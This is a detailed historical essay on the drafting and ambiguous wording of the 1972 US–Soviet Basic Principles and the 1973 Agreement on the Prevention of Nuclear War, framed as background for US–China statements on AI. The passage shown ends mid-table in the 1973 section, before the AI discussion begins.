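# The 1972 Basic Principles and the 1973 Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement: What Broad Pledges Between Rival Powers Achieved, and What They Imply for US–China Statements on AI

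## What a declaratory accord is, and where US–Soviet relations stood in 1972

President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed the Basic Principles of Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in Moscow on 29 May 1972 and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. In the first of these short accords, the two governments promised restraint and renounced efforts to gain a "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense. In the second, they promised to consult urgently whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear war. Less than four months after the second signing, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the superpowers armed opposite sides, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world.

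Governments keep producing such texts, though they are easy to dismiss as ceremony. The joint statements on artificial intelligence that American and Chinese leaders have made since 2023 have much in common with the pledges of 1972 and 1973.

### Three kinds of agreement

Rival governments make agreements of at least three kinds, and the Moscow summit of 22–30 May 1972 supplied an example of each.

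An arms limitation treaty caps weapons and gives each side some way to check on the other. In Moscow the two leaders signed two such agreements, produced by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to two missile defence sites, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of strategic missile launchers for five years. The negotiators wanted to verify compliance without inspectors in each other's territory. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, they settled on "national technical means of verification", chiefly spy satellites, and each side agreed not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide weapons from them.

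An operational agreement prescribes specific conduct or messages for named officials or forces. The example from Moscow is the agreement on incidents at sea, which set out how US and Soviet naval ships should behave when they shadowed each other.

A declaratory accord is a signed or announced statement of intentions between states that sets no limits on weapons, defines no technical procedure and provides no way to check compliance. The Basic Principles fit every part of this definition.

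A dispute over one word at the same summit shows how much this matters in practice. The Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a once-secret account by State Department historians, describes it. The draft Interim Agreement barred both sides from "significantly" enlarging their missile silos, and the Americans wanted to know what "significantly" meant. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in sessions that ran past midnight, and held out for a limit of 15 per cent. The Soviet side gave way on the last morning. But because a silo has both depth and width, the formula allowed its volume to increase by 32 per cent, which Kissinger did not realise at the time. This happened even though the term had a number attached and satellites could help check compliance. The Basic Principles do not define "unilateral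 advantage" at all.

### Binding in law and binding in politics

The precision of a text's terms does not determine whether it is legally binding. A state that breaks a legally binding agreement violates international law, and the injured state may demand redress or stop carrying out its own obligations. A politically binding text rests on the signatories' word. A government that breaks it can lose trust, goodwill and perhaps the other side's restraint, but no one gains a legal claim against it.

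The parties' intention separates a binding agreement from a nonbinding one. The standard example of a nonbinding agreement is the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which President Gerald Ford and other leaders signed at Helsinki in 1975 on the understanding that it bound them politically but not legally. Intentions are not always so plain, and vagueness about legal force can suit every party, at least at the time of the agreement. The law journal article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* describes how readers drew conflicting conclusions about what the Allied leaders had meant at Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam during the Second World War, and suggests that the ambiguity was deliberate.

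The Basic Principles were politically rather than legally binding, as their wording suggests. In the closing articles, the two states "will seek to ensure" that their cooperation rests on a firm basis (American Presidency Project, 1972), whereas in the SALT accords they "undertake" not to do particular things. *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements*, a memorandum by Arnold Horelick, the US intelligence community's senior analyst for the Soviet Union, lists the document as a "Joint Declaration" and a "Summit commitment". Weaker evidence comes from the footnotes to a June 1973 joint statement on further arms talks, published in the US treaty series. In the copy hosted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), they appear to cite the *Department of State Bulletin*, a government periodical, for the Basic Principles and the treaty series itself for the Interim Agreement.

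The 1973 Agreement has the form of a legally binding accord. It is titled an agreement, and its preamble refers to "either Party" and to both states' obligations under the United Nations Charter (Federation of American Scientists, 1973). The preamble also takes the Basic Principles as one of its starting points, so the two governments based an instrument in legal form partly on a political promise. The legal form did not make the content more exact. Article IV, the consultation clause, comes closest to a procedure, but it specifies no officials, messages or timetable. Under the definition above, the 1973 Agreement is therefore also a declaratory accord, despite its legal form.

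An agreement's legal form also determines whether Congress votes on it. The ABM Treaty needed ratification, and the Interim Agreement needed the approval of both houses. Senator Henry Jackson, the leading critic of the missile limits, used the vote on the Interim Agreement to attach an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with inferior forces. Nixon could sign the Basic Principles without a vote. This spared him a fight, but it also meant that nobody in Congress had questioned him on what the text committed the country to or had a stake in defending it later.

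### Détente, peaceful coexistence and the back channel

Détente, French for a loosening, was the relaxation of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s, which the two governments pursued through summits, trade and arms agreements. In 1968 the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had wrecked President Lyndon Johnson's plans for a summit. When Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union was catching up in nuclear weapons. The Soviet force of land-based intercontinental missiles grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT talks. Kissinger explained the administration's reasoning long afterwards in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*. He argued that with the arsenals near parity, extra warheads no longer brought extra influence or security, so the two powers might have a common interest in rules of conduct.

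In his report to Congress of 9 February 1972, reprinted in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Nixon wrote that competition was "likely to be the hallmark" of US–Soviet relations for a long time. He asked for self-restraint in how each side pursued its interests.

Soviet leaders had their own term, peaceful coexistence, for the doctrine that states with opposed social systems should avoid war while their ideological struggle continues. Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, had made it a central line of party policy in 1956. In Soviet usage it ruled out war between the superpowers but allowed support for communist parties and "wars of liberation" elsewhere, though an American might take it as a promise to live and let live. Détente and peaceful coexistence therefore both called for avoiding nuclear war but differed on nearly everything in the Third World.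 The Basic Principles endorsed the Soviet term by name, and according to the Reagan Library study, some officials in NATO capitals worried that this might weaken American resolve to defend Western Europe.

Most of the important business of détente went through the back channel, a private line between Kissinger and the Soviet leadership that ran through Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and bypassed the State Department. Nixon proposed it at his first meeting with Dobrynin, in February 1969. Kissinger and Dobrynin used it for general discussion and crisis management for two years, then for detailed negotiations from early 1971.

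Kissinger gives several reasons for the arrangement. Nixon trusted his own experience, disliked waiting for departments to clear each other's drafts, and wanted "linkage," meaning that progress on matters Moscow cared about would depend on progress elsewhere and on Soviet restraint in general. The State Department preferred to negotiate each issue on its merits. The secrecy extended to Secretary of State William Rogers. Kissinger and Dobrynin fixed the date of the Moscow summit in August 1971, but in October Nixon and Kissinger pretended to Rogers that Gromyko had just brought the invitation.

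Kissinger denies that he negotiated alone, and says that on almost all issues the regular machinery was preparing or conducting a parallel negotiation. That defence is stronger for arms control than for the Basic Principles, since Nixon told Brezhnev on the first day of the summit that Rogers had not yet heard of them. Kissinger also reports, and quotes Dobrynin to the same effect, that the lack of an official record never caused a dispute over what the two men had said. That may be true, but he concedes in the same essay that the American transcripts and Dobrynin's reports do not always match. Such mismatches matter more for a declaratory accord than for a treaty with numbers in it, because a declaratory accord depends far more on a shared understanding of its words. Here only a handful of men held that understanding, mostly in their heads. It was also awkward that on 29 May, the day they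 signed a public code of conduct, Nixon privately assured Brezhnev that he would take no steps against Soviet interests, and added that "you should rely on what I say in the private channel."

### What each side wanted in early 1972

Just before the summit, Kissinger's staff listed the Soviet aims for Nixon in *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, published by the Office of the Historian. "The real turning point was your trip to Peking," they wrote. Nixon had visited China in February 1972, and Moscow now wanted to show the world that its relationship with Washington was closer and more important than Beijing's. A SALT accord and statements of principles would help. The State Department historians similarly judged that the Soviet leaders prized the Basic Principles as American recognition of their full equality as a superpower. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who worked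 on preparations for the summit and later defected, called the acceptance of equality a "powerful boost to Soviet egos".

Trade was nearly as important. During Kissinger's secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, Brezhnev took him aside after a formal meeting and pressed him for credits, offering Siberian gas by pipeline in return, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. When Kissinger pointed out that some of this needed Congress's approval, Brezhnev replied that the Americans wrote their own laws and could change them. Kissinger regarded most economic dealings as favours to Moscow and meant to grant them last.

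The Soviet leaders also wanted to remain free to pursue the ideological struggle. They had armed North Vietnam since 1965, partly to compete with China for the loyalty of foreign communists, and Brezhnev told Kissinger that he was "in no position to negotiate for the North Vietnamese". On arms for the Arab states, Kissinger's staff predicted that Moscow would accept at most a general understanding that would "stop well short of verifiable commitments". A declaratory accord fits that description, which partly explains why the form appealed to Moscow.

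The United States most urgently wanted Soviet help over Vietnam, where the North had launched a large offensive at the end of March. Historians report that Nixon and Kissinger were generous about the Basic Principles partly because they hoped the Soviets would help them leave the war gracefully. The source for this seems to be Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who handled Soviet affairs on Kissinger's staff. Nixon also wanted Soviet restraint in regional conflicts, after crises over the Suez Canal, Jordan, Cuba and the India–Pakistan war of 1971. He had little faith in written pledges. By Kissinger's account, he thought declarations of restraint were "a tool" that would help if they worked and, if they failed, could be used to rally the public against Soviet violations.

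China gave Nixon leverage. Brezhnev said in April that calling off the summit would be "quite a big gift to the Chinese" (quoted in the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance*, 2018). On 8 May, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong and the mining of Haiphong harbour, and the Soviet leaders received him anyway. In his foreword, Kissinger presents this as linkage at work, since Moscow needed a summit to balance the one in Beijing and did not want to endanger West German ratification of its treaty with Bonn. But the historians record that at the time he expected the Soviets to cancel, and proposed that Nixon cancel first to avoid the humiliation.

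The aims conflicted most directly in Egypt. Its president, Anwar Sadat, depended on Soviet weapons and wanted to regain the land that Israel had taken in 1967. In 1970, Dobrynin had recommended that Moscow send pilots and combat aircraft to Egypt to increase the pressure on the United States. Kissinger writes that the American strategy was to show that Soviet arms could not change the situation, so that the Arabs would turn to Washington. Sadat moved part of the way toward Washington in the summer of 1972, when he expelled his Soviet advisers.

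The two governments renounced unilateral advantage while each was seeking it in the same country, and Kissinger says that he and Dobrynin understood each other's strategy perfectly well. What can a pledge with no definitions, procedure or penalty achieve between two such governments?

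## The Basic Principles of May 1972: how they were drafted and what they promised

By early 1972 Washington and Moscow had agreed to hold a summit but had not decided what document it should produce. Dobrynin asked Kissinger whether the Americans wanted a communiqué or some other kind of final statement, and Kissinger promised proposals in a couple of weeks. According to the Office of the Historian's record of that meeting, Dobrynin also pointed out that Kissinger had spoken only of an improvement in relations, whereas Brezhnev had written of a "substantial" one. Kissinger accepted the stronger wording on the spot, an early sign of how easily the two sides could agree on general language. In the same conversation, he would not move on limits for submarine missiles.

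### From Brezhnev's draft to the signing

The Soviets supplied the first draft. On 21 April, at the end of his first session with Kissinger during the secret trip, Brezhnev handed over a paper called "Foundations of Mutual Relations", in Russian with an unofficial English translation. According to the Office of the Historian's transcript, he called it a considered proposal of the government and the Central Committee, and he hoped for at least a preliminary understanding before Kissinger went home. He joked that he would praise Kissinger for strengthening the draft, but that if Kissinger weakened it, Moscow would announce that it had offered a very fine document and that "the blame lies squarely with Dr. Kissinger".

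Three days later Kissinger had a text he could take home. Kissinger (1972), in *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Nixon on 24 April that for the final communiqué they now had "a far stronger and more substantive document than Peking". At the end of the trip, in a second *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he told his deputy Alexander Haig about a statement of principles for the leaders to sign. "No one knows about this," he wrote. He admitted that it did not sound like much, but predicted that people would hail it as a major event at the end of May. Much of the rest of the message is about who would get credit for SALT. Kissinger had arranged to leave one issue open so that Nixon and Brezhnev could settle it in person, and he wanted to stop Gerard Smith, the chief SALT negotiator, from claiming the breakthrough.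 He seems to have valued the principles partly because signing them in public would also bring Nixon credit.

China heard about the Basic Principles before any American ally did. On 16 May Kissinger went through the twelve points with Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations, and told him that Washington and Moscow were still discussing them. "We have not informed any of our allies," he said, according to the memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. The next day Secretary of State Rogers, just back from consultations in Europe, assured Nixon that European leaders seemed to have believed his promise not to negotiate bilaterally on matters of broad European interest.

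Rogers did not know about the text either. At the April session Brezhnev had offered to get rid of his foreign ministry if Kissinger got rid of the State Department, and Kissinger replied that the Americans had made more progress in abolishing theirs. It was a fair description. On 19 May Rogers sent Nixon a list of wording to keep out of the summit communiqué, the separate document in which the two governments would report on their talks. According to the Office of the Historian, he warned against four things in particular:

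- any reference to "peaceful coexistence";
- any general statement of principles that left out freer movement between East and West, or mentioned it only obliquely;
- recognition of the inviolability of existing frontiers;
- the term "equal security".

Ten days later, Nixon had approved documents containing all four. The Basic Principles endorsed peaceful coexistence, and the closest they came to freer movement was a line on cultural exchanges and tourism. Malik and Bush (1972) sent the communiqué to the UN Security Council on behalf of the two governments in *Letter Dated 2 June 1972*. It contains the phrases "inviolability of frontiers" and "the principle of equal security".

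The State Department had some part in the communiqué. On 27 May one of its senior officials, Martin Hillenbrand, sat beside Kissinger while he and Gromyko went through it page by page. But by then Kissinger and the Soviet leaders had been working on the Basic Principles for five weeks without the department. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Principles two days later, on 29 May.

### Did Washington accept the Soviet text unchanged?

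According to American Foreign Relations, an online reference work, the Soviet Union drafted the declaration and the United States accepted it "without significant changes". Readers can check this by comparing Brezhnev's draft with the signed version in the American Presidency Project's *Basic Principles of Relations*.

| Subject | Soviet draft, 21 April | Signed text, 29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful coexistence | "the sole acceptable and essential basis of their mutual relations" | "no alternative" to it "in the nuclear age" |
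| Restraint | No mention; both sides will display "a will to negotiate" | Both "will always exercise restraint in their mutual relations" |
| Unilateral advantage | No mention | Efforts to obtain it "are inconsistent with these objectives" |
| Equality | "the principle of the equal security of the Parties" | "the security interests of the Parties based on the principle of equality" |
| Conflicts elsewhere | A general aim of preventing situations that aggravate world tension | A "special responsibility", shared with other permanent members of the Security Council |
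| Special rights | Neither side claims any or recognises anyone else's | The same, with a line on the sovereign equality of all states |
| Earlier obligations to other countries | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Treatment of embassies | A separate article | Dropped |

The claim holds for most of the document. Moscow chose the format of a preamble and twelve points, and the fourth to twelfth signed principles closely follow Soviet articles, with some reordering. These principles cover arms talks, trade, science, culture, summit meetings, special rights and earlier obligations. The main addition to the Soviet articles is a plan for joint commissions to give the cooperation "a permanent character".

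It does not hold for the clauses that people remember. The Soviet draft has no clause on restraint, unilateral advantage or the Security Council. Americans later judged Soviet behaviour by the clauses on these subjects, and two of the three appear in the very passage that American Foreign Relations reprints to illustrate its point.

By far the most likely explanation is that the Americans wrote the new clauses, though comparing the texts does not prove it. Before seeing the Soviet draft, Kissinger told Brezhnev that where the two powers differed they could still cooperate "to exercise restraint and keep our differences within limits". Washington wanted Soviet restraint in regional conflicts, and Moscow had left it out of its own proposal.

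The remaining question is what the Americans gained by getting their words in.

### Peaceful coexistence and equality

The first principle commits both countries to conduct their relations "on the basis of peaceful coexistence". Brezhnev's draft called this the only acceptable basis for relations, without qualification. The signed version gives the nuclear age as the reason, so an American could read it as saying that two countries able to destroy each other must avoid war to survive. A Soviet official would have recognized the party's own doctrine, which left room for supporting revolutionary movements. Both readings are possible because the sentence does not define "peaceful coexistence".

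Rogers had wanted to keep the phrase out partly for this reason, but Nixon had already accepted similar words in the Shanghai communiqué that he and the Chinese leaders issued in February 1972. Kissinger told Huang Hua that the new principles were "somewhat similar" to the ones signed with Beijing. Nixon would have found it awkward to refuse the Soviets the phrase after accepting similar wording with the Chinese.

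The same principle lists "non-interference in internal affairs" among the foundations of normal relations. Washington could read this as a rebuke to Soviet support for foreign communist parties, while Moscow could read it as a promise that Americans would not press it about how it treated its own citizens. The lack of a reference to freer movement made the Soviet reading easier.

The Americans kept the Soviet draft's phrase "equal security" out of the Basic Principles but accepted it in other joint texts. According to Rogers's list, Moscow connected the phrase with forward-based systems, the American aircraft stationed in Europe and elsewhere that could reach Soviet territory with nuclear weapons. The Soviet side could argue that equal security meant counting those aircraft and allowing the Soviet Union more missiles to make up for them. The signed text refers instead to security interests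 "based on the principle of equality", which is vaguer and gives that argument less support. Yet the communiqué issued with it uses "equal security" in its section on strategic arms. A later joint US–Soviet text held by the Ford Library refers to "peaceful coexistence and equal security" as set forth in the Basic Principles, although the second phrase does not appear there.

Equality also meant the superpower standing that Soviet leaders wanted Washington to recognise. Kissinger encouraged this hope when he told Brezhnev that Washington was dealing with him as a complete equal, with "no pretense of a position of strength". An American could take the word to describe the nuclear balance, while a Soviet leader could take it to mean that the Soviet Union should have a say in any region where the United States had one.

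### Restraint and unilateral advantage

Under the second principle the two countries "will always exercise restraint in their mutual relations". This is the firmest verb in the document, but the phrase "mutual relations" limits it. Nixon and Kissinger needed the pledge to cover arming third countries, since the crises that worried them were in Vietnam, the Middle East and South Asia. Moscow could read it more narrowly and claim to be restrained as long as it did not threaten the United States itself. Kissinger's own summary for Huang Hua, which described the point as restraint in "bilateral relations", is closer to the Soviet reading.

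An American could reasonably reply that the same principle also commits both sides to preventing situations that could dangerously worsen their relations, and that a war between their clients is an obvious case. But the principle still leaves each government to decide for itself which situations are dangerous.

In the most quoted sentence of the Basic Principles, both sides call "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" incompatible with their aims. The sentence is weaker than it sounds when read phrase by phrase.

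The two sides "recognize" that efforts to obtain unilateral advantage are inconsistent with their objectives, but they do not promise to give them up. The word "efforts" makes compliance depend on intention, which neither side could observe. "Directly or indirectly" extends the rule to allies and clients, which was probably what the Americans most wanted from it. But "at the expense of the other" leaves room for a gain that harms the other side only incidentally. The text also sets no baseline for judging advantage, so if the Soviet Union armed a country that the United States already armed, it would be unclear whether it was seeking an advantage or removing one.

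Washington was thinking of Soviet weapons for Hanoi and Cairo, while Moscow could point to the American effort to push the Soviets out of Egypt or to Nixon's opening to China.

The two governments had recently argued over this kind of case. In the early 1972 meeting Kissinger told Dobrynin that Soviet actions had made the India–Pakistan war of 1971 more probable and harder to end. Dobrynin answered that Moscow had urged restraint on India before the fighting. He admitted that it had then stalled a ceasefire until Dacca, the capital of East Pakistan, fell, because agreeing sooner would have damaged its relations with India. He added that Moscow had found American behaviour at the Security Council provocative and suspected Washington of acting in concert with China. Each side thought that it had reacted to events while the other had exploited them. Kissinger said that what the Soviet Union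 did mattered more than what it said, but the sentence he and the Soviet leaders negotiated a few months later contained nothing that would have settled their dispute over South Asia.

### Special responsibility and special rights

The third principle gives the two powers "a special responsibility", shared with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, to do everything in their power to prevent conflicts that would increase international tensions.

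This can be read narrowly, as restating a duty that the five permanent members already had under the UN Charter, or broadly, as describing a condominium, in which two powers jointly rule over other people's disputes. The reference to the other permanent members (Britain, France and China) weakens the broad reading but does not rule it out. Kissinger's descriptions were inconsistent. In April he told Brezhnev that no other countries could "take a global view of events", but in May he presented the principles to the Chinese as a safeguard against special claims.

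Washington valued the duty to prevent conflicts, which in practice meant that Moscow should restrain its clients. Moscow valued the status that came with a special responsibility for peace, because it gave the Soviet Union a claim to take part in peace negotiations anywhere, above all in the Middle East. On that region, the communiqué recorded only that both sides favoured a peaceful settlement. Taken literally, the pledge to do "everything in their power" would have required each government to give the other a great deal of help against its own friends.

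The third principle also sets out the aim of a world in which no country is "subject to outside interference in their internal affairs". In the communiqué issued the same day, the two governments used nearly the same words to make opposing demands on Vietnam. The American side wanted the South Vietnamese to decide their political future "free from outside interference", meaning interference from North Vietnam and its suppliers. The Soviet side wanted American troops and bombers gone so that the peoples of Indochina could determine their fate "without any outside interference". The communiqué at least presented these positions separately, whereas in the Basic Principles both governments signed the same phrase.

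The eleventh principle seems to conflict with the third. In it, both countries renounce "any special rights or advantages in world affairs" and refuse to recognise anyone else's. When Huang Hua asked Kissinger for a specific example, Kissinger replied that the principle made the Brezhnev Doctrine invalid and that "we have inserted this" for that purpose. Under that doctrine, Moscow claimed a right to intervene in other socialist states when it judged that socialism there was in danger, and it had used this claim to justify the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

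That was misleading at best. The draft that Brezhnev handed Kissinger on 21 April already contained the renunciation of special rights, in almost the same words. The signed text adds the recognition of "the sovereign equality of all states", and if Kissinger meant only that addition, he did not make it clear to Huang.

Moscow volunteered the clause against special rights, but Soviet leaders almost certainly did not think it abolished their own doctrine. Its more likely target was a special role for the United States, alone or with China. At the April session Brezhnev complained about a toast in Shanghai in which Nixon said that Americans and Chinese held the future of the world in their hands. Kissinger explained that the toast had followed a very long banquet and much mao tai, the Chinese liquor, and was "not a fully worked-out statement of national policy". Brezhnev had plainly taken it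 seriously.

### Obligations already assumed

Under the twelfth principle, nothing in the document affects "any obligations with respect to other countries earlier assumed" by either side. Kissinger told Huang that the Americans were insisting on the point, although the Soviet draft contains a nearly identical article. He called it a positive formulation of the eleventh principle. For Washington, the twelfth principle reassured NATO and other allies that Nixon had not traded away their guarantees.

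The twelfth principle also reassured Moscow's friends. The Soviet Union had signed treaties of friendship with Egypt and India in 1971, and Brezhnev told Kissinger that his country was fulfilling its "international duty" by arming North Vietnam. A Soviet official could therefore sincerely accept the second principle and go on supplying all three countries under the twelfth. The exception covered much of the conduct that the American clauses on restraint were meant to limit.

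It also undercut Kissinger's claim about the Brezhnev Doctrine. Rogers, whose State Department did not know about the Basic Principles, had warned Nixon in his list against stressing respect for treaty obligations, because of the Soviet–Czechoslovak treaty and the Brezhnev Doctrine. That treaty, signed in 1970 after the invasion, treated the defence of socialism as the two countries' common duty. Moscow could therefore deny claiming any special right in Czechoslovakia and say that it was honouring an obligation to an ally. The fourth principle, which called for the faithful implementation of existing agreements, and the twelfth both supported this argument.

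### How the two governments presented the text

On the day of the signing, the White House released the transcripts of two news briefings on the principles and the communiqué, one by Kissinger alone and the other by Nixon's press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, and Leonid Zamyatin, the head of the Soviet news agency TASS. Four days later, the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, Yakov Malik and George Bush, the future president, jointly asked the Security Council to circulate the text as an official document. This gave the principles publicity and a certain dignity but did not make them a treaty. In the communiqué, the governments stated only a "firm intention" to act in accordance with the principles.

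At home, each government emphasised the parts of the declaration it favoured, and the two leaders' accounts of what had been agreed differed sharply. Nixon, addressing Congress on 1 June, called the declaration a landmark. He said the two nuclear powers had recognised that they had no alternative to living in peace, had committed themselves to restraint in smaller conflicts that might draw them in, and had disavowed spheres of influence. He also warned that Soviet ideology remained hostile to basic American values. Brezhnev, speaking at the end of June at a dinner for the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, said that success in establishing peaceful coexistence did not mean any weakening of the ideological struggle.

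Unlike the Basic Principles, the missile accords came with a list of what contested words meant to both sides. At the end of the session on 27 May, according to the record kept by the Office of the Historian, Kissinger asked Gromyko whether he could give Congress the agreed interpretations of the SALT texts, including what "significantly" meant for the size of silos. Gromyko left the decision to Kissinger, and Congress received the list.

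### George's charge of a pseudo-agreement

In *Managing U.S.–Soviet Rivalry* (1983), a book he edited on how the superpowers might prevent crises, Stanford political scientist Alexander George judged the Basic Principles to be in part a pseudo-agreement. The two governments appeared to have agreed on rules for their competition but had agreed only on the wording.

His reasons concern the two sides' purposes as well as the wording. Moscow wanted recognition of its equality and of peaceful coexistence, while Washington wanted to curb Soviet activity in the Third World, and one document seemed to satisfy both. The two sides had not agreed on how far competition in third countries could go. Nor had they distinguished regions where one power's interests clearly outweighed the other's from regions where both had a lot at stake, which George thought any workable rule would need to do. American leaders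 also raised expectations that the text could not support by presenting the principles to the public as a code of conduct.

The drafts support him on the second, third and eleventh principles. The words "in part" matter, though, because the articles on trade and science hid much less disagreement. The communiqué also set up commissions to support those articles, one for commerce, due to meet in Moscow that summer, and one for science and technology.

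The men who drafted the Basic Principles also understood the text's double meanings, as their handling of European borders shows. At the same session on 27 May, Kissinger objected to the word "inviolability" because it seemed to rule out raising a territorial question even peacefully, and Gromyko pressed for it because previous American governments had used it. The final communiqué has "territorial integrity" in one paragraph and "inviolability of frontiers" in another, so that each side could quote its preferred phrase. If anyone was deceived, it was the allies, the public and Congress, none of whom had seen the drafts.

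In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Kissinger defended the principles as a standard for judging whether relations were really improving, which the United States could invoke when it resisted violations. He said they were never a legal contract. This is close to Nixon's view of such declarations as a tool, and it has some merit, since a government that has signed a promise of restraint is easier to embarrass than one that has not. But the Soviet Union had signed the same promise, and could hold the United States to the Soviet reading of it.

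## The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War: from a Soviet non-use proposal to a duty to consult

In May 1972, while Kissinger was still negotiating the Basic Principles, Moscow sent him a more troublesome draft, a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union would promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger explained his objections, but Brezhnev kept returning to the idea, and on 22 June 1973 Brezhnev and Nixon signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. The agreement grew out of the Soviet draft but contains no such promise, and its most definite provision is a duty to consult.

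The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) writes in its short history of the agreement that, at the end of the Moscow summit, the two countries exchanged "some general ideas" about preventing war and continued the discussion for a year. This account omits the Soviet draft and Washington's work, with secret British help, to remove the draft's substance.

### What Moscow proposed, and whom it threatened

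In the Soviet draft, the two states "undertake the obligation not to use nuclear weapons against each other". This wording is second-hand, from a newspaper article printed in 2006, when the British Foreign Office released its papers on the subject. *Soviets befuddled by British civil service*, a post by the blogger webofevil, reproduces the article. The wording fits what Kissinger told the British at the time, that Moscow wanted an unqualified renunciation.

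The clause would have undermined NATO's plan for defending Western Europe. The Soviet Union and its allies had much larger conventional forces there, and NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop an attack by other means. That threat deterred Moscow only as long as Soviet leaders believed an American president might carry it out. If the president had promised by treaty never to use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, Soviet leaders could have sent tanks into West Germany and expected their own cities to stay safe. The clause also would have protected only the two signatories. Read literally, it left them free to use nuclear weapons on each other's allies, and so to fight a nuclear war over Germany without striking each other's territory.

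China had even more reason to worry, because it had no American guarantee. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. Under the clause, Moscow could still have attacked China with nuclear weapons, while Washington would have given up its strongest deterrent to such an attack.

Moscow had already proposed something more drastic during the SALT talks in July 1970, according to *Preventing Nuclear War*, a dispatch from London by the American journalist Kleiman (1973). If the superpowers learned that another nuclear power was planning a "provocative" attack, they would act together to prevent it, or retaliate jointly if they were too late. China was the obvious target, though Britain and France also had nuclear weapons. Washington immediately refused the proposal and told its NATO allies about it, in case they heard of it from someone else and suspected a deal.

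In 1972 Kissinger neither refused nor told the allies, with one exception.

### Hullabaloo

Kissinger told the British, speaking to Sir Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, in late July 1972 and meeting Sir Thomas Brimelow, a senior Foreign Office diplomat, at the White House on 10 August. The British code-named the affair "Hullabaloo" but did not share the name with Kissinger.

According to Brimelow's record of the meeting, published by the National Security Archive, Moscow had by then sent a second draft. It took some account of the superpowers' allies, but like the first it would have left the Soviet government freer to act against China. Kissinger wanted a counter-proposal within ten days. He disliked both of the drafts his staff had written, so he asked Brimelow to help produce another that day. Brimelow and Helmut Sonnenfeldt worked on it after the morning session and took the result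 to Kissinger at 4:30 p.m.

It was an odd way to draft American policy on nuclear weapons. Kissinger said that no American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposals and that he had consulted no other NATO government. Because he had shut out the State Department, he had few people to turn to, so he relied on Brimelow, an experienced foreign diplomat who could also warn him how the text would look from Europe.

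Britain had its own reasons to cooperate with Kissinger. On the same visit Patrick Nairne, a defence official, asked about American help in modernising Britain's submarine-launched missiles. James Schlesinger, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, offered him four options, three of them based on the newer American Poseidon missile or its successor. Trend called this a "separate issue" in his report to the prime minister, Edward Heath. Still, a government that needed such a large favour from Kissinger was in a weak position to expose his secret or oppose him outright.

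Brimelow would have preferred no agreement. He wrote that any text Moscow might accept would probably weaken confidence in the American deterrent and raise new doubts in NATO. But he did not think Britain could talk the White House out of negotiating, so he advised his government to focus on making the next American message "as harmless as possible". His first contribution was language affirming that the United States would stand by its treaty commitments and the UN Charter. Both points remained in the signed agreement. Kissinger saw at once that the joint draft offered Moscow little beyond recognition of the two superpowers' status, and he accepted that the Soviets might drop the idea in response.

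They did not. On 7 September, Kissinger and Dobrynin met for two minutes at the White House and exchanged messages, which Kissinger's office filed under "Nuclear Understanding", according to the source notes in the State Department's *Post-Moscow Summit Discussions and Issues, June–August 1972*. Kissinger discussed the subject in Moscow a few days later, with Gromyko in October, and with Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, in Beijing in February 1973. The British kept supplying language, and in March Kissinger praised a new draft by Brimelow. According to the British minute quoted in webofevil's newspaper article, he called it "longer, more comprehensive, more vague" and said that it seemed to convey more than earlier versions while meaning much less.

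In April 1973 Kissinger spent an afternoon at the British embassy with Trend and Brimelow. The "nuclear document" was first on his list of topics, but they began by talking at length about the "Year of Europe", his forthcoming campaign to renew the Atlantic alliance. According to the White House record, he promised that the administration would never knowingly make a deal at Europe's expense. Asked whether he believed in détente, he said that Washington could not believe in it. He thought Moscow was trying to loosen America's ties with Europe and Japan and to isolate China, though he allowed that what began as a tactic might in time become "the real thing".

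### Zavidovo and the rewriting of Article I

The main bargaining took place from 5 to 8 May 1973 at Zavidovo, the Politburo's hunting lodge northwest of Moscow, where Kissinger spent about 25 hours talking to Brezhnev. The first session dealt mostly with the nuclear agreement.

A week later, on 15 May, Kissinger gave Chinese diplomats in Washington the Zavidovo draft, with White House comments on each article, and the last Soviet draft for comparison. The White House memorandum of the conversation, which the CIA has published, includes both. Readers can check them against the signed text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1973). Moscow had by then given up the flat non-use clause of 1972. The table shows how Article I, which replaced that clause, changed.

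| Subject | Last Soviet draft, spring 1973 | Signed text, 22 June 1973 | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear danger | The two states "solemnly agree to remove the danger of nuclear war" and of nuclear use | Removing the danger is "an objective of their policies" | A present duty, which Moscow could have cited against American plans for first use |
| Dangerous situations | The two states "attach great importance" to preventing them | They "will act in such a manner as to prevent" them | The lower rank of crisis prevention beside the nuclear promise |
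| Military confrontations | The two states "will do all that is necessary not to allow" them | They will act so "as to avoid" them | An open-ended duty, which might have included overruling an ally |
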